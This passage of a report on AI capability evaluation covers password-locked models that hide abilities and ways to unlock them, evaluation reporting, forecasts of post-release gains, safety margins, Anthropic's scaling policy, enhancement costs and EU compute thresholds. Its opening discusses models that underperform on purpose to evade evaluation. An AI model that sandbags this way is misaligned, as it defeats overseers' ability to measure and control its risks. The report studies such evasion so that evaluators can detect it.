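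Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score answers, with no demonstrations, but it needs far more attempts. One version generated 640 answers in each of 50 rounds, or 32,000 in total, and trained on the best 64 from each round. When the locked model produced random text, there was nothing to reward and training failed completely. Qu's puzzle experiments had the same problem. If a model never succeeds during training, a failed reinforcement learning run is therefore weak evidence that it lacks the ability.

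Real hidden abilities may be harder to recover than these. Greenblatt and colleagues had trained the strong behaviour into the models shortly before hiding it, which may have made it unusually easy to bring back. In a toy experiment, models that had been locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock. The locks also weren't designed to resist clever prompts, so the experiments can't be used to compare prompting with fine-tuning. The experiments cover only abilities that some prompt could reach, not those that tools or a scaffold would add.

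Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* adds ordinary reasons why fine-tuning might fail. A model may do a task best by a method unlike any that people use, in which case training it to imitate human solutions would limit its performance. Fine-tuning may also need more examples than the evaluator has.

METR suggests running an entire evaluation on a password-locked model and checking whether the lock changes the final score. This would test the evaluation team's judgement as well as its methods, since the team would have to notice from the transcripts that something was missing.

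### What an evaluation report should state

Another evaluator can judge the remaining gap only if the report describes the attempts to close it. The guidance from METR, AISI, CAISI and McFadyen and colleagues suggests that a report should contain:

- the exact model version, its reasoning setting, and whether the team could fine-tune it
- the scaffold, prompts and tools, and how the team chose them
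- the limits on tokens, turns, time and money, with the share of failed runs that reached each
- the number of submissions allowed, any feedback on them, and how the final answer was picked
- scores at several budgets, with the number of tasks and runs behind each
- development and test scores, before and after any correction for spurious failures
- the causes of the remaining failures
- the checks for leaked answers and cheating, including how much of the transcripts people or software read
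- the working time spent on elicitation, and the score after each round of changes, including changes that didn't help
- a declaration that the team knows of no easy way to improve the result dramatically

The score after each round is useful for the same reason as a budget curve. Suppose two teams both finish at 60%, but one scored 40, 54, 59 and 60 over four rounds, and the other 40, 45, 52 and 60. The second team would probably gain more from further rounds, because its scores were still rising quickly when it stopped.

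System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, often include a human reference point. According to METR's 2026 review, the card for Claude Opus 5 compares the model's scores on AI research tasks with scores that people reached after a set time, such as 8 or 40 hours. This makes a pass easy to interpret, but to judge a failure, a reader also needs to know the agent's budget and how close the agent came to passing.

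Two of AISI's own posts from 2026 show which items are easiest to leave out. Both are short summaries, and McFadyen and colleagues' paper describes its methods in much more detail.

| Item | March post on token budgets | May post on time horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | 50 million tokens, or 1,000 turns in Irregular's tests | 2.5 million tokens |
| Scores at several budgets | Yes | For the network attack, but not for the main results |
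| Scaffold | Mentions compaction | Describes it as simple |
| Likely direction of error | Says that low limits understate ability | Says that the limit and the scaffold understate ability |
| Causes of failure | General remarks only | Not given |
| Time spent on elicitation | Not given | Not given |

In the May post's one informative check, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under the token limit, and solved the sixth every time without the limit. For that model and those tasks, the token limit explains the whole shortfall. The published horizons for weaker models are too short, but readers can't tell how much a better scaffold would lengthen them.

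## How much a model may improve after release

Even a well-tested model can improve after release, because someone may later find a better prompt, scaffold or training method. Evaluators can look for the best result that today's methods allow, but they have to forecast the effect of methods that nobody has invented yet. That forecast depends on how much access outsiders have to the model.

| Access | What outsiders can change later | Can the developer step in? |
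|---|---|---|
| Sending prompts | Prompts, tools, scaffolds, token budgets, and how they choose among answers | Yes, by monitoring use or restricting access |
| A fine-tuning service | All of that, plus whatever training the service offers | Yes, and the developer can also screen the training data |
| The weights (the trained parameters) | Everything, including reinforcement learning, extra layers and the removal of safeguards | No, once copies are in circulation |

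The developer of a hosted model will probably keep improving it too, but can test each new version before release. A forecast for a hosted model therefore mainly has to cover what outsiders can add. For an open-weight or stolen model, the forecast also has to cover further training.

### Measurements on one base model

METR (2024) measured both kinds of gain on GPT-4. It gave agents 195 tasks, such as repairing a server or answering a hard question with web access, and allowed 500,000 tokens for each. It left out GPT-4 Turbo, which probably had a different base model.

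METR first kept its simplest scaffold fixed and compared versions of GPT-4 from different stages of OpenAI's training. The GPT-4 base model, with an example of agent behaviour in its prompt, succeeded on 5% of the tasks (±2 points at 95% confidence). The June 2023 version succeeded on 30% (±6), a gain that METR puts at 26 points. Switching METR's best agent from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 raised the success rate by a similar amount.

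METR then kept the June version fixed and improved the scaffold. It added tools for browsing, editing files and viewing images, and finally a reward model that chose the best of eight proposed actions at every step. METR had trained the reward model on 8,947 human ratings through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. These changes, which roughly followed the course of a year of METR's scaffold work, raised the score to 38% (±6).

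The 8-point gain METR measured wasn't statistically significant. If the two scores were independent, the 95% interval for the gain would run from about −0.5 to 16.5 points. For setting a safety margin, the upper end of that interval matters more than the lack of significance, because the data are compatible with a gain about twice as large as the measured one.

The 26-point gain is a poor estimate of improvement after release because it includes the training OpenAI did before releasing GPT-4. METR also spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, so the true gain from training may be smaller. The 8-point gain is closer to what outsiders might add to a hosted model, but it could be too low because OpenAI's service offered only training on examples and METR left out several obvious techniques, such as training the agent on human demonstrations. METR concludes that it may be hard to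 improve a model dramatically once its developer has trained it well for agent work, though it still expects substantial room for improvement.

More recent evidence on scaffolds supports the same conclusion. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared these two coding agents, built by the models' own developers, with METR's default scaffolds, using Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. Neither agent let the models complete longer tasks than the default scaffolds did. One of METR's scaffolds is a very simple loop, so these models apparently didn't need much more than that.

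Other changes to fixed models have made a large difference, such as OpenAI's context-management features for GPT-6 Astra and the larger token budgets in AISI's hacking tests. METR couldn't have found a gain from larger budgets in its 2024 study, because its GPT-4 agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens.

All of these compare setups, and none follows one model through several years of new methods. An open-weight model would suit such a test, because nobody can withdraw it or change it unnoticed. Evaluators could retest it every six months with the best methods available, once at the original token budget and once at whatever budget people then use. The difference between the two results would show how much of the improvement came from a larger budget rather than better methods.

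### A forecast of tenfold a year

In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Lifland, Becker and Campos tried to estimate the trend from published results. They wrote the paper for SaferAI, an organisation that was working on quantitative risk assessments of leading models, and describe it as background for experiments they hadn't yet run. They count a technique as an enhancement if setting it up takes at most 10% of the original training compute and running it takes at most 100 times the original inference compute, though they call both limits very arbitrary.

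Their main measure is the "total CEG", the compute-equivalent gain from the best affordable combination of enhancements available at a given date. It applies to an "average task", a hypothetical mean of the tasks that matter for risk. They calculated it in three steps:

1. They adjusted each published CEG to the average task by judgement. They put WebGPT's gain at 20 for question answering, decided that this covered two of the five kinds of task they cared about, and multiplied 20 by 2/5 to get 8.

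2. They combined similar enhancements, using an exponent for overlap. The tools before Toolformer had a total of 9, and Toolformer had a CEG of 7 with an exponent of 0.3, so the new total was $9\times7^{0.3}$, or about 16.

3. They ranked the five types of enhancement by total, from $C_0$ down to $C_4$, and gave each one less weight than the one before:

$$\text{total CEG}=C_0\times C_1^{M}\times C_2^{M^2}\times C_3^{M^3}\times C_4^{M^4},\qquad M=0.6$$

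By October 2023 their totals were 169 for data, 161 for solution choice, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolding and 16 for tools. The formula combines these into about 45,000, but the result is about 1,200 if M is 0.3 and about 2.4 million if M is 0.8. The growth rate is less sensitive to M, with their fitted line rising fourfold a year when M is 0.3, tenfold when it is 0.6 and fortyfold when it is 0.8.

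Lifland and colleagues ask readers not to take the tenfold figure too seriously, and the details support their caution. WebGPT's multiplier would be about 3 instead of 8 if it were averaged on a log scale. The total for data rises from 30 to 134 at a step where their table lists no added gain, and leaving out that jump would cut the overall figure by more than half. They also suggest that no enhancement could make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming, which would cap GPT-2's gain on that task below 10,000, but their formula gives a larger gain than that for the average task.

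The forecast has two further biases, which Davidson and colleagues expect to roughly cancel out. Later enhancements use more compute than earlier ones, so part of the trend comes from higher spending, but the data must also omit many enhancements that nobody had measured. The data also come from successive models, although the question is how much one model gains over time. Returns should diminish for a single model, and Davidson and colleagues suspect that some techniques, such as majority voting, help only once. They expect more from new tools, better fine-tuning data and better agents.

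METR's results give a rough check on the rate. If GPT-4 had about ten times the training compute of GPT-3.5, as Davidson and colleagues assume, then a tenfold increase in training compute corresponds to about 26 points on METR's tasks. A year of scaffold work, worth 8 points, then has a CEG of $10^{8/26}$, or about 2. The top of the interval, 16.5 points, corresponds to a CEG of about 4, which barely reaches the low end of the forecast.

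Reasoning training is weaker evidence for the forecast than it first appears. It arrived within a year of the last enhancement in the table, and Epoch AI's central estimate of its gain is tenfold, but that estimate is for mathematics and science, and the gain on an average task is probably smaller. The gain also came from developers training new releases, so people who could only send prompts to an older model didn't get it. Finally, Epoch AI's best guess for all improvements in training efficiency, including pretraining, is also tenfold a year, so enhancements could have delivered that much alone only if pretraining methods had contributed nothing.

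The forecast's 10% limit on setup compute now looks too low for open-weight models. By its own figures, Cursor used more than five times the original model's compute to turn Kimi K2.5 into Composer 2.5. A risk assessment for Kimi K2.5 that used the 10% limit would not have covered an enhancement that large.

### Setting a margin

A safety margin is the gap between the score that would be dangerous and the lower score at which a developer acts. METR recommends raising the measured score to account for later scaling or for some number of months of further elicitation, then comparing the result with the danger threshold. Lowering the threshold by the same amount has the same effect.

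Suppose a developer decides that a hosted model would be dangerous if it could pass 60% of a set of hacking tasks. Suppose also that ten times more training compute adds 20 percentage points on this test.

1. Choose the period. The developer retests every nine months and would need three more to strengthen its safeguards, so the margin has to last 12 months.

2. Estimate the gain. The developer assumes that outsiders' methods will be worth four times the training compute after a year.

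3. Convert the gain to points. On a log-linear curve it is $20\times\log_{10}4$, or about 12 points.

4. Lower the threshold from 60% to 48%.

If the model scores 45% with a 95% interval of 41% to 49%, the developer can't be confident that its true score is below the 48% threshold. Under METR's protocol, the developer would run the tasks again until the whole interval is below the threshold, correcting for stopping early, or else treat the model as above it.

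The assumed gain matters a great deal. This table gives the lowered threshold for other assumptions, with everything else the same.

| Gain per year | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times, as in the rough conversion of METR's result | 57% | 54% | 48% |
| 4 times, the low end of the forecast | 54% | 48% | 36% |
| 10 times, its central value | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| 40 times, its high end | 44% | 28% | Below zero |

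A model that scores 45% is acceptable over 12 months if the gain is fourfold and unacceptable if it is tenfold, and current evidence can't rule out either. If the threshold falls below zero, the straight line no longer describes the test and the method no longer works. A fixed period is also a problem for an open-weight model, because people can keep improving copies for as long as they want.

A developer can skip the conversion if it has measured gains in points on a similar test, as METR did. Lifland and colleagues also came to prefer forecasting performance directly. But a gain in points applies only near the score where it was measured.

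### How Anthropic's policy has changed

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) aimed for tests that would trigger stronger safeguards while a model was still a factor of six in effective compute below the level of concern. It planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools.

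The sixfold buffer was mainly meant to let training continue safely during testing, so only part of it was left for later enhancements. Suppose a model's measured effective compute has increased almost fourfold, but the measure misses three months of enhancements. If enhancements increase effective compute tenfold a year, three months of them multiply it by about 1.8, and the combined increase is about 7, slightly more than the buffer. If they increase it fourfold a year, the combined increase is 5.7, just within the buffer.

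The policy's tests of autonomous ability were also designed to be cautious. A task counted as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts, because Anthropic expected that a 10% success rate would be easy to improve. The model reached the threshold if it passed half the tasks. Ten attempts are rather few for detecting a 10% success rate, since a model with that true rate would fail all ten about 35% of the time.

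The 2023 definition of a dangerous model also covered capabilities the model could gain from further post-training that cost less than 1% as much as its training. Minerva's fine-tuning, at about 10%, would have exceeded that limit. If a released model turned out to be more capable than it had appeared in tests, Anthropic would stop offering it to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks.

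According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the October 2024 version dropped both the sixfold buffer and the 1% figure because Anthropic had found that specific methods could go out of date and judged the science of evaluation too immature to determine how large a buffer should be. Instead, testers had to match the effort expected of real adversaries and estimate informally how further research would change the results. Anthropic also began running the regular tests every six months instead of every three, because the shorter interval had left teams too little time to test thoroughly and improve their methods.

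Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defined the margin qualitatively, by requiring Anthropic to judge whether a model was unlikely to reach a dangerous threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". If Anthropic couldn't establish this, it would treat the model as having passed the threshold. The six months were calendar time because Anthropic had no metric for the effect of enhancements. The rule allows for steady progress but deliberately excludes surprising advances, which could cause the largest forecast errors.

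Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the July 2026 version has no numerical buffer. It requires a report every three to six months on the risks of all publicly deployed models, including capability evidence and monitoring plans. Anthropic must publish an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model or has an internal model that poses significantly greater risks. Neither condition mentions an existing model that outsiders have learned to use better, so Anthropic could leave such a gain unreported for up to six months, until the next regular report.

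### Margins or monitoring

Davidson and colleagues recommend acting before a model reaches the level of concern. They suggest triggering safeguards at a lower success rate on each task, or after fewer passed tasks. This margin gives a developer time to build the safeguards, and it works even if nobody notices a new method of improving the model. However, it will also restrict some models that would have stayed safe.

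They also describe an alternative for hosted models, in which the developer monitors requests and outputs, restricts features, and limits how often people use the model. A developer that can find and stop dangerous enhancements this way needs a smaller safety margin. It then doesn't have to rely on a guess about a growth rate that might be twofold or fortyfold. But it has to recognise dangerous uses among many ordinary ones, and these measures don't affect copies running on other people's computers.

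Retesting last year's model with a new scaffold is fairly easy, and it replaces a forecast with a measurement. But if the result is alarming, the developer of a hosted model can restrict access, while the developer of an open-weight model can only warn people and help them prepare.

For a hosted model, a developer can combine a margin with frequent tests, which shorten the period the margin has to cover. In the invented example, a tenfold annual gain requires a 20-point margin for 12 months but only 10 points for six. Even a developer that tested every day would need a margin large enough to last while it strengthened its safeguards. With an open-weight release, the developer can't correct a mistake later, so the margin has to be large enough on the day of release.

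## What enhancements cost and who can use them

How much a released model improves depends partly on how many people can afford to improve it. In 2023, almost anyone with some technical skill seemed able to. Davidson and colleagues cited an estimate that the compute used to train GPT-4 cost about $50 million. Fine-tuning in their survey typically took less than 1% of pretraining compute, which for GPT-4 would have cost less than $500,000. The cheapest methods took less than 0.01%, or under $5,000.

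Copying a known method is still cheap, but leading developers now spend heavily on scaling up reinforcement learning and finding new methods.

### Adding up the bill

An enhancement costs compute to set up, compute each time someone uses it, data and skilled labour. Over n uses, the total is

$$\text{cost}=S+D+L+n(r-r_0)$$

where S is the setup compute, D the data, L the labour, and r and r₀ the price of one use with and without the enhancement.

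Suppose a company fine-tunes an open-weight model to fix bugs in its own software.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Setup compute | Renting chips for the final training run | $1,000 |
| Data | 2,000 solved bugs, at $20 each to check | $40,000 |
| Labour | Two researchers for two months, at $350,000 a year each | $117,000 |
| Use | 200,000 bugs, at 50 cents more than before | $100,000 |

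The salary is roughly what junior research scientists earn at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The other figures are invented. Setup compute, the part papers usually report, is less than 0.5% of the $258,000 total.

The cost is very different for someone who copies the work. If the company publishes its data and code, an outsider with 100 bugs to fix pays about $1,000 for training and $50 in extra running costs. If the company publishes the trained model, the outsider pays only the $50.

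Anyone who copies a published method also avoids repeating the failed experiments behind it. Epoch AI notes that MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers, use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs.

### The price of reinforcement learning at the frontier

According to Epoch AI, until about September 2024 developers typically used 100 times more compute for pretraining than for post-training, so even tripling post-training compute added little to the total cost of training. As post-training takes up more of the budget, such increases cost more.

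Developers also need good training problems and environments, simulated settings where the model acts and software scores the result. Both take time to build. Testing a new method costs more on a larger model because the model has to work through the environments in every test. Epoch AI thinks this is partly why OpenAI built GPT-5 by post-training a smaller model than GPT-4.5.

Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, which Epoch AI estimates took $5.8\times10^{24}$ FLOP to train. Cursor's figures imply that this was 15% of Composer's total training compute, which would put the later training at about $3.3\times10^{25}$ FLOP.

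If an H100, a widely used AI chip, performs 400 trillion operations a second in practice and rents for $3 an hour, the later training would cost about $70 million. This estimate is rough, partly because reinforcement learning often uses chips less efficiently than pretraining. But most people who could download Kimi K2.5 couldn't afford even a tenth of that.

### What small budgets have achieved

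After OpenAI released o1, several other developers built reasoning models within months, some with several times less training compute. People with much smaller budgets could then copy the reasoning by fine-tuning on another model's worked answers.

For *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with reasoning written by a Google Gemini model. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about $21 at $3 per chip-hour. The $21 excludes the work of choosing the 1,000 questions from a pool of about 59,000. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 8 to 17 out of 30, helped by a simple technique that made it reason for longer. It still trailed o1-preview by about 14 percentage points on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions.

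DeepSeek used far more data to distil R1 into smaller models. According to Epoch AI, about 4 billion tokens are enough for this. Training a 14-billion-parameter model on them once takes about $3.4\times10^{20}$ FLOP, or 0.02% of the compute used to pretrain Qwen2.5-14B.

At the same rental price, that costs about $700. Generating the text can cost more than training on it. If R1's output costs $2 per million tokens, 4 billion tokens come to $8,000.

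| Model | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (37 billion active parameters) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled into Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled into Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled into Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled into Qwen, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Distillation appears almost completely successful on MATH but less so on GPQA, where the smallest model scored only 9 points above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Small models probably can't store enough of the knowledge that GPQA's science questions require. Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad abilities.

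Distillation also depends on access to the teacher model, which the teacher's developer can restrict. To reason well in many different environments, a model probably still needs reinforcement learning on its own attempts. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation lets a developer approach broad frontier ability with several times less compute, but not ten times less.

Many scaffolds are free. Anyone can download OpenCode or mini-SWE-agent, which roughly matched Claude Code on the easier tasks in Liu and Han's tests. The user still needs a capable model and has to pay for its tokens.

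With weaker models, the choice of free scaffold matters more. Mingbird, which Wang and Huang built for small models, is also free and runs on an ordinary Windows computer. The table gives average scores, from 0 to 1, on 18 office, research and coding tasks.

| Scaffold | 2 billion parameters | 4 billion | 12 billion | 35 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mingbird | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| goose | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
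| OpenCode | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.90 |

OpenCode was almost useless with the smallest model and about as good as Mingbird with the largest. In 21 of OpenCode's 72 runs, the model never used a tool. So a free scaffold can help someone with a small model very little, unless its developers designed it for small models.

Mingbird's lead over goose with the 4-billion-parameter model could easily be due to chance. On τ²-bench, an independent test of customer-service tasks, Mingbird scored 86% with a model of that size, against 79% for the benchmark's own simple agent. But its lead wasn't statistically significant on the retail and airline tasks, which left the most room for improvement. On nine of the 18 tasks, a later version of Mingbird scored about 0.13 lower than the original with both models tested, although the drop was statistically significant only with the smaller model.

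Mingbird makes small models much better at finishing tasks that have a clear written specification. Nothing in these tests suggests that it gives them the abilities of a frontier model.

### Why cheaper methods haven't closed the gap

If small developers can copy so much for so little, it might seem that they should soon catch up with the largest. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why they may not. A developer turns money i into compute at a rate set by hardware prices, $f_h$, and compute into performance at a rate set by algorithms, $f_a$:

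$$p=f_a(f_h(i))$$

When either rate improves, a given level of performance costs less to reach, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Pilz and colleagues also describe a performance effect, in which the same improvement lets a developer get more from a fixed budget. The largest developers therefore keep their lead and tend to reach new capabilities first, while others reach them later.

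This reasoning was originally about training, but it also applies to enhancements. The leading developers can download mini-SWE-agent too and attach it to a better model.

The argument also gives a rough prediction of the lag. Suppose a follower always has 1/R of the leader's training compute, both budgets grow c-fold a year, and both developers get the same a-fold annual gain from better algorithms. The follower then matches the leader's current effective compute after

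$$t=\frac{\ln R}{\ln(ca)}\ \text{years}$$

A tenfold gap is a reasonable value for R, since Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency tenfold, which is Epoch AI's best guess, the predicted lag is about seven months. Epoch AI's range for efficiency growth is 2 to 50 times a year, which gives a lag of 12 months at the low end and 5 months at the high end.

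Most of the developers with less compute release their weights, so the lag of open-weight models is a convenient comparison.

| Measurement | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's capability index, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 with a stricter match |
| Nine public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| Eight private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, October 2026 | 6–7 months |

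Epoch AI calculated the four-month lag by taking the best open-weight model on each day and finding the last date on which no closed model was significantly better. This method counts a statistical tie as catching up. The lag grows to six months if the open-weight model has to score strictly higher. The average capability gap was 8 points on the index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

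Epoch AI thinks the four-month lag may be an underestimate, because developers of open-weight models seem to tune them more heavily to public benchmarks and closed developers don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models* found nearly twice the lag on private tests as on public ones, which supports the first point. However, evaluators often run private tests through outside hosting companies, which sometimes serve open-weight models badly and make them look worse than they are.

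According to Interconnects AI, standard comparisons of coding ability use a shell and a simple loop rather than the scaffolds that developers train their models in. It isn't clear whether this favours open or closed models.

The measured lags fall roughly within the predicted range of 5 to 12 months, which fits the argument of Pilz and colleagues, but the range is so wide that this is weak evidence. The lag also hasn't been shrinking, which is better evidence. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, and the WeirdML team found that the gap had grown since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025.

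Individual releases can still narrow the gap suddenly. In May 2026, Dario Amodei estimated that China was 6 to 12 months behind the United States in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) points out that ten weeks later, Moonshot released a model that rivalled the leading American ones on key benchmarks. Those benchmarks didn't specifically test hacking, and in October Epoch AI still found a lag of 6 to 7 months in that area.

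Pilz and colleagues also write that the lead matters less on tasks with a performance ceiling, such as reading handwritten digits, because followers catch up once the leader can't improve any further. Many of the tasks in the Mingbird tests may have such a ceiling, since a model with 2 billion parameters came within 0.12 of one with 35 billion.

When a developer releases a model's weights, others can use the model without paying to train it. The open-weight lag, the time open models take to match the frontier, therefore shows when outsiders can download an ability, which may be long before they could afford to create it. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, in August 2025 models that fit on a consumer graphics card matched frontier models from a year earlier or less.

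For dangerous abilities, the lag gives people time to prepare. Pilz and colleagues suggest that large developers use this time to test for risks, share what they find with governments and build defences with their stronger models. That may work better in computer security than in biology, where defence could be much harder than attack. Even in computer security, the time is short. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each.

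### Rules triggered by training compute

Enhancements that need little compute are a problem for laws that use training compute to decide which models need scrutiny. Under the EU AI Act, general-purpose models trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP are presumed to pose systemic risk, and their providers have extra duties.

Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that this measure was becoming less reliable. Their best example is o1, which probably took less than 10% more compute to train than GPT-4o. It scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, and using the same extra compute for more pretraining would have made almost no difference. Compute totals also usually omit the training of reward models and, in distillation, of the teacher model. They can't include tools or scaffolds, because people add those after training.

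Lowering the threshold wouldn't solve this. If pretraining alone had become more efficient, regulators could adjust the threshold from time to time. But nobody knows how much capability each kind of post-training compute adds, or how the kinds interact.

In the EU, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only in exceptional circumstances, when the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes the underlying test as whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, with the one-third figure as an indication of such a change. If the company can't know or estimate the original compute, the threshold under the guidelines is a third of $10^{25}$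 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of $10^{23}$ FLOP for other general-purpose models.

The test applies only to modifiers other than the original provider. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that further training by the original provider counts as part of the same model's lifecycle, so the provider's duties continue. A modifier who passes the test generally has duties only for the modification. But if the model has systemic risk, the modifier must meet all the systemic-risk duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

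The modifications described above are either well above or well below the threshold of one-third of the base model's compute. Composer 2.5 used about 17 times that amount, if Cursor's figures are right. Distilling R1 into the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model used about 1/1,600 of it, although it made the model much better at reasoning. A new scaffold uses no training compute, so it can never reach the threshold, however much capability it adds.

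The rules are still changing. Bertuzzi (2026), of the news service MLex, reported in April that dozens of models would soon exceed the systemic-risk threshold, and that the Commission hadn't committed to updating it despite requests from experts and governments. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review among the Commission's priorities for the year.

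The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, took effect on 27 July. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) also reported new guidance on general-purpose models that month, so a company close to the one-third threshold should check the latest version. The rules for these models became enforceable in August. The EU's AI Office has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those fail, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

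Epoch AI and the Google DeepMind writers criticize compute thresholds but don't recommend abandoning them. Before training starts, a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use. An auditor can check the amount afterwards, and the figure is comparable across companies. New capabilities will also probably continue to appear first in the most expensive models, as Pilz and colleagues argue. A threshold can therefore be used initially to pick out models for closer examination, though it doesn't measure how dangerous they are.

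The filter works less well for modified models, because a small amount of compute can make a large difference to them. The 2025 article suggests researching better compute measures and combining them with benchmarks and expert testing. Regulators could then ask how much a modification had improved a model's dangerous abilities, regardless of how much compute was used. Those tests would be difficult to run when thousands of people can modify the same open-weight model.

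The article also suggests regulating organisations or particular uses of AI instead of individual models. Rules for organisations would cover the few companies that can afford frontier reinforcement learning, along with their spending on experiments and teacher models. They would miss an individual who adds a free scaffold to a downloaded model. Rules on uses could cover that person, but would usually apply only after the model was in circulation.
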